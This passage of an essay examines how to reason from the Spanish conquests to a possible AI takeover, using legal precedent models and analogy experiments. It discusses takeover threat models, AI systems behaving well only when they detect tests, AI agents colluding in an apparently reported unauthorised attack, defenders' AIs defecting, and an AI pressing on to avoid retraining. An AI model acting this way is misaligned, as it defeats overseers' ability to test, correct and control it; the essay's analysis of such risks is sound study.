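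In *Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy*, the philosophers Weber and Wang (2025) use this case to show how policy makers should reason from one place to another. Their procedure, the HMVA model, draws on Hesse's distinction between horizontal and vertical relations and on PICO, a medical checklist for specifying the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In their vertical analysis, they ask why reducing class sizes succeeded in Tennessee. They then examine the counteracting mechanisms that California's policy triggered.

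Their other example is a nutrition project that the World Bank transferred from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie had discussed it in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). The project taught mothers how to feed their children better, but in rural Bangladesh men often did the shopping and mothers-in-law often decided who ate what. The mechanism broke down there because the mothers who received the advice did not control the food. A comparison of the two countries' feeding practices could have revealed this problem in advance. Foreseeing the California problem required asking instead what would happen to the supply of teachers once every school tried to do the same thing.

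We can ask the same question about a hostile AI that begins to coordinate large numbers of copies. Its activity might leave records. Cortés could speak to an ally in private, but messages between AI systems pass through computers that somebody may be monitoring. METR counted the messages between OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI gave it data for the investigation. Such records are a limiting cause with no close counterpart in 1519, although in this case the investigators read the messages after the attack.

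## Combining several differences into one conclusion

The conquests and a future AI differ in many ways, some of which strengthen the comparison and some of which weaken it. If every difference strengthens the comparison or leaves it unchanged, the precedent supports an a fortiori argument, and nobody has to work out how large the effects are. If even one difference weakens the comparison, that argument fails and the conclusion depends on the sizes of the effects.

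### The strict test in law

Lawyers often cite an earlier case that differs from the present one in several ways. Under the philosopher John Horty's *result model*, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes it, the precedent forces the same result if every difference leaves the new case at least as strong for the side that won the earlier case. Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, also uses the relevant differences between the two cases to check whether the precedent forces a result.

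When factors are simply present or absent, the test has two parts. The new case must have every factor that favoured the winner, and it must not have any factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. If W is the set of factors for the winning side and L the set for the losing side, this means

W(precedent) ⊆ W(new) and L(new) ⊆ L(precedent),

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

Suppose a bakery sued a former employee for taking its bread recipe to a competitor, and won. Two more bakeries then bring similar claims.

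| Factor | Favours | First bakery | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee promised secrecy | Bakery | yes | yes | yes |
| Bakery kept the recipe in a safe | Bakery | no | yes | yes |
| A skilled baker could work it out from a loaf | Employee | yes | yes | yes |
| Bakery had told a supplier | Employee | yes | no | no |
| Employee helped invent the recipe | Employee | no | no | yes |
| Result | | Bakery won | Bakery must win | Not forced |

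The second bakery has everything that helped the first, and less against it. The third has a factor against it that the first court never had to weigh, the employee's part in inventing the recipe, so the strict argument no longer applies. The third bakery may still win, but somebody has to judge whether its advantages over the first outweigh that factor.

According to *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022), judges who reach this point must prefer the factors on one side, which means preferring the values that a decision for that side would promote. Historians need evidence about how much each factor mattered, because a causal question can't be settled by preference.

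### Factors that come in degrees

Many factors vary in degree. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secrets and could compare amounts. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) shows it working on facts from *Crown Industries v. Kawneer* (1971). Crown, which made hydraulic power packs for automatic doors, accused Kawneer of copying them. But Crown had already revealed its design to a few outsiders, and the more outsiders a company tells, the weaker its claim to have a secret.

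HYPO's argument for Kawneer cited *Midland-Ross*, in which a company lost after telling outsiders its secret. The reply for Crown was that Midland-Ross had told 100 people, far more than Crown had, and that the company in *Data General* won after telling 6,000. Kawneer's rebuttal was that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret.

Neither precedent passes the strict test. Crown had told fewer people than Midland-Ross, so Midland-Ross's defeat did not force Crown's. Crown had also told fewer people than Data General, but it lacked the confidentiality agreements that helped Data General win, so Data General's win did not force a win for Crown. The court relied on *Midland-Ross* and rejected Crown's claim. Telling fewer people than Midland-Ross removed the a fortiori argument against Crown, but the difference was too small to change the result.

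*Waiting on Weighting* (Ashley and Rissland, 1988) describes waiting as long as possible before assigning weights to competing factors. This is good practice in history too.

### Using the test on history

To apply the test to a historical precedent, we replace the factors for the winner with enabling causes and the factors for the loser with limiting causes. But a historical precedent doesn't bind anyone. A court that decides for one side has judged how the factors compare, whereas an expedition may succeed against the odds. If Cortés had a 20% chance of success, a new case that passes the test has at least a 20% chance, provided the causes work the same way.

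This also changes how we should interpret conflicting precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which two decided cases force opposite results in a third, so the decisions are inconsistent. The outcomes of two expeditions can conflict in the same way without any mistake, because one was lucky. The conflict may also mean that our list of causes is incomplete.

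The result model requires the new case to have every factor that favoured the winner, including any that made no difference. Horty's other model, the *reason model*, is less demanding. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that some of the winner's factors may have been enough to outweigh the other side, and then a new case needs only those. Judges usually write down their reasons, but nobody did that for the fall of Tenochtitlan, so we have to use the causal model to work out which factors we can leave out.

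### Differences between the conquests and an AI takeover

The outcome here is that an AI system takes control of a large state within a few years and nobody manages to remove it. The table is for a future system assumed to be capable of attempting this.

| Difference in the AI case | Sign | How secure the sign is |
|---|---|---|
| The system can run many copies of itself | Plus for holding power; zero to a modest plus for winning it | Fairly secure |
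| It starts with detailed knowledge of its opponents | Plus | Fairly secure |
| Its advantage in planning and persuasion is larger than the Spaniards' | Plus | Secure if the advantage exists |
| Messages travel almost instantly | Unknown | Opposing routes |
| People can shut it down | Minus | Secure, but the size is in doubt |
| People can test and retrain it | Probably minus | Moderate |
| It depends on hardware that people run | Minus | Secure until it controls its own supply |
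| Defenders have AI too | Probably minus | Depends on whether their systems stay loyal |
| No epidemic is weakening its opponents | Minus | Fairly secure, unless it starts one |
| It has no soldiers of its own | Minus | Secure until it controls enough machines |

Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed. Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of writing about human societies, so a hostile system would begin with far more information than he had. However, Kokotajlo grants that presumably no AI would have experience of taking over the world, though he suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefits as experience.

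The Mexica could not examine Cortés before he arrived, change his aims or switch him off. He could also feed his men from the country around him, whereas an AI system needs a steady supply of electricity and working chips, which people could cut off.

Defenders with their own AI should be harder to defeat than defenders without it, which weakens the comparison. Kokotajlo thinks that one system could still take over a world full of lesser AIs if it were somewhat better than the others. If he's right, the difference weakens the comparison less, but still weakens it. It would strengthen the comparison if the defenders' systems joined the attacker, as the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés. OpenAI's agents have already cooperated with one another in an unauthorised attack, so defenders can't assume that their systems will stay on their side.

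If the outcome is control of the whole world, the lack of a world emperor to take hostage also weakens the comparison. In that respect, humanity looks more like the Maya, who had no single ruler, than the Mexica.

The AI case therefore fails the strict test, because it includes obstacles to a takeover that the conquests didn't face and lacks some factors that helped the Spaniards. Cortés's success doesn't imply that an AI would be even more likely to succeed. The obstacles don't show that a takeover would fail either, because the factors in its favor might outweigh them.

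### Whether shutdown settles the matter

Some people treat the off switch as decisive by itself. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* calls such a factor a *knockout factor*, meaning that by its nature it outweighs anything on the other side. A critic can challenge a supposed knockout factor by asking whether it is present, or by finding a precedent in which it was present and the other side won.

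*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, by the economist James Miller, catalogues precedents for thirteen ways that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could cause a catastrophe. In one of its examples, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally left old test code running on a server on 1 August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what to switch off. In another, regulators have the legal power to close a major bank but often rescue it because its collapse would do too much damage. In a third, OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model, and users who had grown attached to it or built their work around it protested until the company brought it back.

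Miller takes the Knight Capital case to disprove the assumption that supervisors can reliably intervene in automated processes. The case does show that people with an off switch can use it too late, and the other two cases show that they may not want to use it. That is enough to reject shutdown as a knockout factor. But the difference still gets a minus sign, because an AI that people can switch off is less likely to take control than the same AI with no off switch. We also can't infer from three failures how often people stop a malfunctioning system in time.

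The sign for testing is less certain. Miller describes how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and ran the engine cleanly only during those tests. If developers keep changing an AI system until it passes their tests, they may similarly produce one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Testing would then make a takeover more likely by giving people false confidence, even though it also makes one less likely by catching dangerous systems. The net sign is probably minus as long as developers catch some of the dangerous systems and don't put too much trust in the systems that pass.

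### Counting the same difference twice

A long list of differences can look stronger than it is, because its entries may overlap. "People can shut it down" and "it depends on hardware that people run" are partly the same point, because people shut a system down by controlling its hardware. On the other side, "it can run many copies", "it works around the clock" and "it does a year's work in a week" are largely three ways of saying that it can do a lot of work.

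Suppose each of the two points about hardware, taken alone, would halve the attacker's odds of success. If the odds start at 1 to 4 and we count both points in full, they fall to 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6%. If both points describe the same protection, we should count that protection only once, which gives odds of 1 to 8, or about 11%.

The general rule is to multiply by the effect of the first difference, and then by the effect that the second one has *given the first*:

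new odds = old odds × r(first) × r(second, given first).

Here *r* is the number by which a difference multiplies the odds. If the second difference adds nothing once we have accounted for the first, its *r* is 1. If the two differences partly overlap and work in the same direction, the second difference's *r* lies between 1 and the value it would have alone. For example, control of the hardware would deserve some extra weight if people could still cut the power after the ordinary shutdown command had failed.

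Grouping the entries before weighting them makes overlaps easier to see. CATO, a successor to HYPO, had thirteen factors for each side in a trade secret dispute and arranged them in a hierarchy, with the specific factors at the bottom. In a similar hierarchy for AI, shutdown and hardware would both fall under "people control what the system runs on".

Different safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Suppose testing, monitoring and shutdown would each stop 70% of hostile systems. If they fail independently, a hostile system has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 chance of getting past all three, or about 3%. But if all three depend on someone noticing that the system is hostile, which happens 70% of the time, a system that nobody suspects will pass its tests, set off no alarms and give nobody a reason to switch it off. Hostile systems then get past all three safeguards 30% of the time, the same as if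 there were only one.

### If the conquerors had no advantage in cunning

Kokotajlo attributed the conquests partly to the Spaniards' cunning and experience, but remarked that his conclusion would be even stronger if they had no such advantage. They would then have succeeded without it, so an AI would need less of an edge than he had supposed.

This applies the reason model's logic to history. If the other factors were enough without cunning, a new case needs only those factors. The inference is sound if the important remaining factor was technology, since an AI could plausibly have a technological advantage too. It also holds if that factor was division among the conquerors' opponents, provided an AI's opponents would be similarly divided.

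The comparison fails if disease or luck explains the rest of the Spaniards' success. They still won, so if we give less credit to one cause, we have to give more to others, and an AI might not have those other advantages. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that cunning made the difference, a 20% chance that technology did, and a 30% chance that disease or luck did. (These figures are invented, and treating the causes as rivals is crude, because several probably worked together.) We then learn that cunning had no effect. The other two explanations keep their two-to-three ratio, so technology rises to 40% and disease or luck to 60%.

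Learning this lowers the chance that the decisive factor was cunning or technology, which an AI might share, from 70% to 40%. If technology was decisive, an AI needs less than Kokotajlo thought, but it is now more likely that we can learn little about AI from the conquests.

The remark looks much better with different starting figures. If technology began at 45% and disease or luck at only 5%, learning that cunning had no effect would raise them to 90% and 10%. The chance that an AI could share the decisive factor would barely fall, and the AI would need a smaller advantage. Kokotajlo probably had figures like these in mind, since he gave little weight to disease or luck. Readers who give more weight to the epidemics or to Cortés's narrow escapes have good reason not to accept the remark.

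### How strong a conclusion a few precedents can support

Three conclusions are easy to confuse: that a takeover by a small force is possible, that it requires a smaller advantage than people suppose, and that it is likely.

One clear case is enough to refute a general claim. Someone who says that no force can take over without being stronger than all its opponents combined is wrong if Cortés did it. How Cortés differs from an AI doesn't matter here, because the claim covers every force. Kokotajlo was originally arguing against this claim, and the conquests are good evidence that it is false. But an AI takeover might still be impossible for another reason, such as a shutdown procedure that always works.

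The second conclusion requires a rough idea of how large each difference is. Because Cortés gained most of his army after he landed, the conquests support the claim that an attacker can *start* far weaker than its opponents if it can gather strength along the way. They don't show that an AI could succeed with an advantage as small as the Spaniards had. The advantage an AI would need rises with each minus in the table and falls with each plus.

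To conclude that a takeover is likely, we need to know how often such attempts succeed. If three out of nine comparable expeditions succeeded, the rate is about 33%, and if it was three out of ninety, the rate is about 3%. Both figures refute the claim that small forces never win, but they imply very different levels of danger. We would then have to adjust the rate for the differences between the cases, and multiply it by the chance that an AI makes an attempt in the first place:

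P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

If there were a 10% chance of a serious attempt and a 30% chance that it would succeed, the probability of a takeover would be 3%. The conquests are evidence only about the chance of success, not about whether an AI would want to take over.

Forecasters usually look for such rates in a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI, while granting that such an AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Dramatic stories are a poor substitute for a reference class. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* recommends stories for conveying risks but not for prediction, because most are too specific to be probable and have short, simple chains of causes.

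### Miller's catalogue of precedents

Miller's catalogue has far more than three cases. Besides Cortés and Pizarro, it covers mercenaries who turned on their employers, Soviet factories that met their quotas with useless nails, and fungi that control ants' behaviour. Miller wants to show that worries about superintelligence extend patterns that have already caused serious harm.

He often mentions differences, but almost always as reasons to think AI is more dangerous. After describing how Cortés won with modest advantages, he adds that a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage in foresight. He also says it would have a greater edge in persuasion than the Bolsheviks had in 1917, and could do what the Stuxnet computer worm did to Iran's centrifuges on a vastly larger scale. Each of these differences may well strengthen the comparison. But together they support an a fortiori argument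 only if someone has also looked for differences that weaken it, and the entry on Cortés omits the fact that the Mexica had no way to test him or switch him off, as people might with an AI.

Miller discusses oversight and shutdown at length elsewhere in the catalogue, but through cases in which they failed. The clearest difference he counts in humanity's favour is in the conclusion, where he writes that we, unlike past victims, can see the pattern in advance. Atahualpa had no such warning at Cajamarca, but a warning helps only people who act on it, so this difference may have little effect.

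The entries also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Cancer appears once as an example of seeking power and again as an example of deception. Factory farming, plantation slavery and the policy of launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack also each appear under two headings. One case can reasonably illustrate two points, but a reader who added up the thirteen lists would count these cases twice.

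*Precedents for the Unprecedented* catalogues disasters, which can show that each kind of failure happens but not how often, because Miller chose the cases for their bad outcomes. In a comment on the article, he agreed that it would have been stronger with examples of successful defences. Readers could then start to ask what the societies that kept control had that the Mexica and the Incas lacked, and whether we have it too.

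## Errors that come from judging differences by intuition

Others besides Miller find that almost every difference shifts the comparison in the same direction. People can easily form an opinion about a difference as soon as they hear of it, before asking what the factor did in the precedent. Experiments suggest that people who know the causes are fairly good at judging whether a difference strengthens or weakens a comparison, but someone arguing from history has to work out the causes first.

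### Experiments with invented animals

In 2008 the psychologists Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak asked people to compare pairs of fictional animals. *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems* (Myers and Gentner, 2017) reproduces one pair. Animal A has flaky skin, strong forearms, a weak immune system, and blocked oil glands. Flaky skin and strong forearms each tend to cause blocked glands, while a weak immune system tends to prevent them. Animal B has some or all of the first three features. Participants either rated how similar the two animals were or estimated how likely B was to have blocked glands too.

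Animal A is the precedent here, and the blocked glands are the outcome. The skin and forearms are enabling causes, and the weak immune system is a limiting cause.

In 2009, Colhoun and Gentner repeated the experiment with 70 students at Northwestern University (*Inference processes in causal analogies*). Thirty-six students rated similarity and 34 rated likelihood, each judging nine pairs.

| What animal B shares with animal A | Similarity (out of 10) | Likelihood of the outcome (out of 100) |
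|---|---|---|
| Both enabling causes and the limiting cause | 7.53 | 74.4 |
| Both enabling causes only | 6.35 | 89.4 |
| One enabling cause and the limiting cause | 5.01 | 46.1 |

When the limiting cause was removed, the students rated B less similar to A but the outcome more likely. Removing an enabling cause lowered both ratings. Under Hume's rule, both removals would have lowered the likelihood, but the students' answers followed the table of signs. Lee and Holyoak had found the same order.

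### The dispute over what the experiments show

Holyoak and colleagues take the result as evidence against every earlier computer model of analogy. In those models, confidence in a conclusion rises with the quality of the match between the two cases, so the animal with all three shared features should have seemed most likely to have blocked glands. They also repeat Rips's 1990 objection to theories based only on the form of a statement. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, it mattered that the sun's greater mass *causes* the planets to revolve around it. Replacing "causes" with "and" preserves the statement's form but gives us much less reason to expect anything about electrons.

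According to one theory, people build a causal model of the precedent, transfer it to the new case, and run it to see what would happen.

Colhoun and Gentner accept the result but defend structure-mapping, Gentner's theory that an analogy rests on shared relations. They argue that the outcome is only one of many inferences an analogy supports, and that the analogy's strength should reflect all of them. They gave 22 more students a list of possible inferences about animal B, such as that its forearms tend to produce blocked glands, and asked which were probably true. On average, the students accepted 81% of the inferences when B shared all three causes, 54% when it lacked the limiting cause and 41% when it lacked an enabling cause. The similarity ratings followed the same order.

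These averages depend heavily on which items were on the list. When B lacked a cause, the list included an extra item saying that B had it, which almost nobody accepted. Without that item, the 54% average rises to 67%. The list also included the claim that a weak immune system tends to prevent blocked glands in B, which few students accepted when they hadn't been told that B had a weak immune system. If we leave out both items, the average is 85% without the limiting cause and 81% with it, which reverses the order.

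Both camps agree that anyone arguing from a precedent to a particular outcome needs to know how likely that outcome is. Myers and Gentner also say that people estimate this by reasoning about causes. They think this reasoning happens after the analogy has supplied the causal model, while Holyoak and colleagues treat it as part of the analogy. This disagreement matters for a theory of how the mind works but has little bearing on how to judge a historical argument.

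### What a precedent adds to a list of causes

Another of Colhoun and Gentner's experiments tested what people learn from a precedent besides its causes. Some students read only about animal B and its causes, while others learned the causes from animal A. The two groups gave similar estimates. The estimates rose when students also learned that the outcome had occurred in A. For an animal B with one enabling and one limiting cause, they went from around 40 to 66. The groups had only about ten students each, but the result makes sense because the precedent showed that the enabling cause had been strong enough to overcome the limiting one.

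Myers and Gentner developed this point by asking 32 students how likely an outcome was in animal B, given that it had occurred in animal A. Animal B always had one enabling cause and one limiting cause. Animal A had the same two causes plus a second enabling cause in one version, or a second limiting cause in the other. The students put the likelihood at 47 in the first version and 62 in the second. They seem to have reasoned that a cause that had overcome two obstacles should be able to overcome one of them.

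In a second experiment, animal A again had one enabling cause and two limiting causes. When B had the enabling cause and one of the same limiting causes, the average estimate was 62. When B instead had a limiting cause that A had never had, the estimate fell to 49, close to even odds. The students did not assume that the enabling cause could overcome every limiting cause. The same reasoning makes sense for the conquests. Cortés's success is evidence about how far a shortage of men can hold back a small force, but not about the effect of an off switch, because he never faced one.

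We can also reason backwards, from an outcome to its causes. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was on, rain becomes a less likely explanation, because the sprinkler would have been enough. Holyoak and colleagues' theory predicts that a limiting cause, which works against the outcome, weakens this effect, because one enabling cause is then less likely to have been enough. So the obstacles Cortés faced are some evidence that both steel and allies contributed to his success.

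In all these experiments, the experimenters told the students which features tended to produce the outcome and which tended to prevent it. The results show that people can use causal roles they are given, but the experiments didn't test whether people can identify those roles themselves, which is the hardest part of the task. Historical records don't come with the roles labelled. It took a long dispute to establish even that smallpox probably helped the Spaniards in 1521, and the size of its effect is still uncertain. The students also had no reason to care whether an imaginary animal had blocked glands, whereas people who argue about AI usually care a great deal about the answer.

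The wording of the question may make differences harder to judge. Ichien (2023) reports that in ambiguous comparisons, people tended to give relations more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference. If this carries over to historical comparisons, someone who asks how AI is different may think first of features, such as its speed or its lack of a body, and only later of what those features would do.

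### Judging a difference by how striking it is

Intuition can lead us to give faster planning too large a plus. An AI system might plan a campaign in an hour that would take a human staff a month, but this would have made little difference to Cortés if planning was never the slow step. He spent much of his time marching inland, waiting for possible allies to decide and getting ships built for the lake, none of which faster planning would have shortened by much. Better planning might have made a large difference, but that is a separate advantage and needs its own entry.

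The same habit leads people to ignore dull differences. Kokotajlo thought that what the Mexica most needed was pikes, which are just long poles with points. The equivalent for AI might be a rule about who can order new chips.

People who make this mistake usually stop after describing the difference. They say how many times faster the AI is but not what the speed would change. To correct this, we can try to finish the sentence "With this, the events of 1519 to 1521 would have gone differently because ...". If we can only repeat how large the difference is, we don't yet know whether it strengthens or weakens the comparison.

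### Mistaking a handicap for a limiting cause

Cortés had no authority to conquer anything, and the governor who had sent him wanted him arrested. This was an obvious handicap, since it brought a hostile army to the coast. But it also meant he could expect punishment if he went home with nothing, which may have kept him in Mexico when an authorised commander would have withdrawn. An AI system that expected its developers to retrain it as soon as they found out what it was doing might have a similar reason to press on.

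An apparent strength of the defenders can mislead in the same way. The Aztec and Inca empires had working systems for collecting tribute, which made them rich and powerful, but the Spaniards could leave those systems in place and collect the tribute themselves.

The words "despite", as in Kokotajlo's conclusion, and "even though" often introduce this mistake. One check is to look for a force without the handicap. The Spaniards who came to arrest Cortés had legal authority and twice as many men, and he beat them. This was a single battle between Europeans, so it provides little evidence about conquest, but it shows that neither advantage guaranteed a win.

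People who learn to look for hidden benefits can easily find too many, because almost any weakness can be presented as a strength with enough ingenuity. The claim that Cortés's illegal status spurred him on needs evidence as much as the more obvious claim that it held him back. Until there is evidence, both possible effects belong in the model.

### Leaving out the other side

Suppose an attacker has a tenth of the defenders' strength, and AI then makes the attacker five times as strong. The ratio goes from 1:10 to 1:2, which looks alarming. If AI also makes the defenders five times as strong, the ratio returns to 1:10. If it makes them only twice as strong, the ratio is 1:4. AI's effect on the contest depends on how much each side gains, so we can't judge it from the attacker's gain alone.

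The attacker's advantage still gets a plus, because we find its sign by holding the defenders fixed. The mistake is to leave the defenders' advantage off the list. This is easy to spot because every sentence in such an argument has the same subject, either "AI" or, in arguments on the other side, "we". Rewriting each sentence with the other side as its subject usually reveals the missing advantage. For example, "AI will be able to search for weaknesses in software" becomes "defenders will be able to search for weaknesses in software", which is also true.

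An advantage that both sides share can still help one of them more. The ability to strike without warning may favor whichever side strikes first, while the ability to repair damage quickly may favor the defenders. To work out which side a shared advantage favors, we have to ask who can make better use of it.

### Counting differences instead of weighing them

The table of differences in the previous section has three pluses, six minuses and one unknown, but the minuses don't necessarily outweigh the pluses. The count depends on how we divide up the entries, and it treats every difference as equally important.

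Suppose an attacker starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Three differences each multiply the odds by 1.2, and one divides them by 4. The pluses win by three to one, but the new odds are

(1/4) × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.11,

which is a probability of about 10%. The single minus outweighs all three pluses.

Counting causes is reasonable when we know only whether each one enables or limits the outcome. Colhoun and Gentner found that a simple rule came close to their students' estimates. The rule divides the causes that favor the outcome by all the causes present. With equal weights, it gives 67% for the animal with all three causes, 100% for the one without the limiting cause, and 50% for the one with a single cause of each kind. The students had no information about how strong each cause was, so they could hardly have done much better. When the precedent did contain such information,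 as in Myers and Gentner's experiments, the students used it. Counting gives 50% for one cause of each kind, but the students gave 62 when the enabling cause had already overcome two obstacles.

We usually know at least roughly which causes mattered most in a historical case. A good way to use this knowledge is to ask which single difference would change the conclusion most if it turned out to be false. If nobody can answer, they have probably been counting differences instead of weighing them. Another sign of this mistake is a list that grows whenever someone challenges one of its entries.

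### Choosing the causal story to fit the sign

The other mistakes are mostly careless, and people tend to correct them when someone points them out. The procedure itself creates a less obvious one. Whether a difference strengthens or weakens the comparison depends on what the factor did in the precedent, so anyone who wants a particular answer can search the history for a role that gives it. They can often find one, because the conquests are well documented and historians disagree about them so much.

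| Difference in the AI case | A story that gives a plus | A story that gives a minus |
|---|---|---|
| It has no home country | Cortés's superiors tried to stop him, and it would have none | His ships and first soldiers came from Cuba, and it would have no such base |
| Nothing like it has existed before | The Incas' inexperience helped Pizarro, and we would be inexperienced too | Pizarro had Cortés's example to copy, and it would have no example |
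| It faces many states at once | Rivalry among local peoples gave Cortés his allies | The Maya had no single ruler to capture, and held out |

All six stories have some historical support, so a person can choose among them without saying anything false. An advocate could take the middle column and a critic the right-hand one, and each could cite good historians for every entry. Each would then have a list of differences that all strengthen the comparison or all weaken it, and would probably regard that pattern as a discovery about the conquests. Until someone has compared the sizes of the effects, all three rows should be filled in with a question mark.

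This mistake is hard to see in a single argument because the finished argument looks like a sound one. It states what the factor did, then how the new case differs, and then whether the difference strengthens or weakens the comparison. The error is in the order in which the person thought of these steps. It is easier to see across several of the person's arguments. Someone might call Spanish experience decisive when explaining how Pizarro won, then call it unimportant when a critic points out that no AI has experience of conquest. Kokotajlo avoids this by admitting that an AI would lack experience. He separately suggests that intelligence might make up for it, so a critic can see that claim and ask for evidence.

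A long run of differences with the same sign is also suspicious, because most new cases are a mixture, and someone who has looked hard for differences on both sides will usually have found some of each. The run may still be accurate, since a new case can be worse in every respect.

### The complaint that "AI is different" can answer anything

AgentMa (2026) accuses people who worry about AI of a general version of this mistake. *But AI is Different* starts with three reassuring arguments and the standard reply to each. The first argument is that societies have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so we can control AI. The reply is that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any of those populations. The second is that humans and chimpanzees don't strictly optimise for anything, so we shouldn't expect AI to. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent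 system would find ways to do so that we can't foresee. The third is that current systems don't improve themselves in a runaway loop, because they need more computing power. The reply is that a system a step above us would get around that limit.

In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa objects that this pattern can be used to dismiss any precedent, and identifies three moves behind it. The first puts superintelligence outside every group of past cases. The second treats intelligence as able to remove any obstacle. The third, "disanalogy on demand", relies on vague descriptions of the future system, which let it differ in whatever way the argument needs. With these moves in place, neither sceptics' evidence nor any present system can refute the believers' scenarios. The essay attributes the enormous spread in well-informed people's estimates of the risk to the premise that AI is different, and illustrates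 that spread with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5.

The essay illustrates how badly such arguments predict with a passage by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the factions of the Russian Revolution. They argued fiercely about things like whether Russia was unique, but none anticipated the ideas about markets and dispersed knowledge that now seem more relevant to economic development. The essay adds that even with full archives, we still can't agree on the causes of past events, such as the end of slavery, so predicting something unprecedented by reasoning alone should be even harder.

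A critic who responds to a reassuring precedent by saying only that superintelligence would find a way has not named an obstacle, said what it did in the past, or explained how the AI would remove it. The critic could give the same response to any reassuring precedent, so it doesn't depend on the details of this one.

But the essay's answer about coerced populations includes one difference with a sign and one without, and it is a mistake to accept or reject them together. The first is that these populations had limited power. This implies that their weakness helped their masters keep control, which historians could test by asking whether revolts succeeded more often where the rebels were stronger. If they did, greater power has a minus sign for control, meaning that it makes a population harder to control. The second difference, that AI would be more alien, is a much weaker claim because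 it comes with no explanation of how having human goals affected the chances of a revolt.

Evidence can also affect the premise. The essay appeared in May 2026 and relied on current systems showing no self-improvement. Anthropic's figures from that September, on how much of its AI research Claude leads, are relevant to how firm this supposed limit is, though they don't show a runaway loop. Sceptics and believers should both take them into account.

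One of the best replies to the argument about archives came from Luci, an account that identifies itself as an autonomous AI agent and acknowledges a stake in the question. Luci pointed out that the argument applies equally to the sceptic. If we know too little to say that AI is different from past cases, we also know too little to say that it is relevantly the same, so grouping it with past technology scares is as much a guess as leaving it out. Luci then argued that wide uncertainty about outcomes with very unequal stakes is a reason for caution. This last step needs more support, because how much caution is worthwhile also depends on its downsides and on whether it would work.

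The argument about archives is also weaker than it seems. Its other example is that economists can't agree how much the internet contributed to GDP, but people who disagree about the size of an effect may well agree on its direction. As the dispute over Spanish weapons showed, we can often tell whether a difference strengthens or weakens a comparison without settling how much the cause mattered.

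Another reader replied that we have to reason about mechanisms to answer some questions. In this reader's view, the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but a poor one to whether AI could do all human intellectual work, because there is a much clearer way for AI to do so than there ever was for electricity or television. The reader named a difference and said what effect it would have, which AgentMa's opponents often fail to do.

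The essay also goes too far in calling "AI is different" the premise that arguments for AI risk depend on. Kokotajlo and Miller both argue from AI's similarity to historical precedents, so a reader who wanted to dismiss *Precedents for the Unprecedented* would be the one saying "AI is different". Both sides can use the phrase, and each tends to notice only when the other does.

### Barnett's case against analogies

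Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox, later made a broader criticism in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024). He accepts that analogies can help to explain an idea, but objects that people constantly mistake them for arguments and often intend them as arguments. A vivid comparison then gives the impression that someone has a specific and credible model of AI when no such model exists.

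Barnett also complains of a double standard. People who worry about AI readily criticise analogies that make it sound harmless, such as the comparison with Google Maps. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who rejected that comparison because a person thought about what Google Maps should look like and wrote code that determined it, whereas developers don't produce AI systems this way. Barnett agrees that it is a bad analogy, but he asks whether the comparison with chimpanzees, in which AI would be to us as we are to them, is much better, and whether its supporters should examine it as rigorously.

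Cotra's objection is a good example of how to criticise a comparison. She names a factor, the programmer who decides what the software does, and it is easy to see how that helped make Google Maps predictable. Criticising the chimpanzee comparison in the same way would mean asking what gave humans power over chimpanzees and what might have held humans back. Chimpanzees did not build the first humans, test them or control their food supply, whereas people have the equivalent powers over AI. These differences weaken the comparison, but how much they weaken it is a separate question. Someone who criticises the Google Maps comparison in this way but has never done the same with the chimpanzee comparison is applying the double standard that Barnett describes.

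Barnett's main objection applies fully to an analogy that offers only a picture. It applies less to one that comes with a causal model, because anyone can inspect the model. He could reply that we then need only the model and can drop the analogy, but a precedent adds evidence that the causes in the model can actually produce the outcome. Colhoun and Gentner's students gave higher estimates when they knew that the outcome had really occurred, and they were right to, because it showed that the enabling causes could outweigh the limiting one. Similarly, Cortés's conquest is evidence that steel, allies and division can be enough to bring down an empire, which a diagram of those causes can't show on its own.

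One of Barnett's readers suggested, as a compromise, treating analogies as weak evidence that a good model or reference class overrides. This is a fair rule where a good model exists, but there isn't one yet for an AI system taking over a state. Someone who refuses to consider any precedent will still have intuitions about such a takeover, and these probably come from half-remembered precedents.

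### Deciding on the causes first

Writing the causal model before anyone names a difference is the most direct protection against choosing a causal story to fit a judgment already made about whether the difference strengthens or weakens the comparison. The model can be revised if a difference later seems to require it, but the revision should include a reason from the history, and the old version should stay visible to others.

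The job is better split between two people. One writes a causal model of the conquests without knowing which differences will come up, and the other lists the differences without seeing the model, so neither can adjust one to suit the other. This protection is incomplete, because anyone who knows the model is for a discussion of AI can guess some of the differences. A historian with no interest in AI would be a better choice to write the model than an advocate or a critic.

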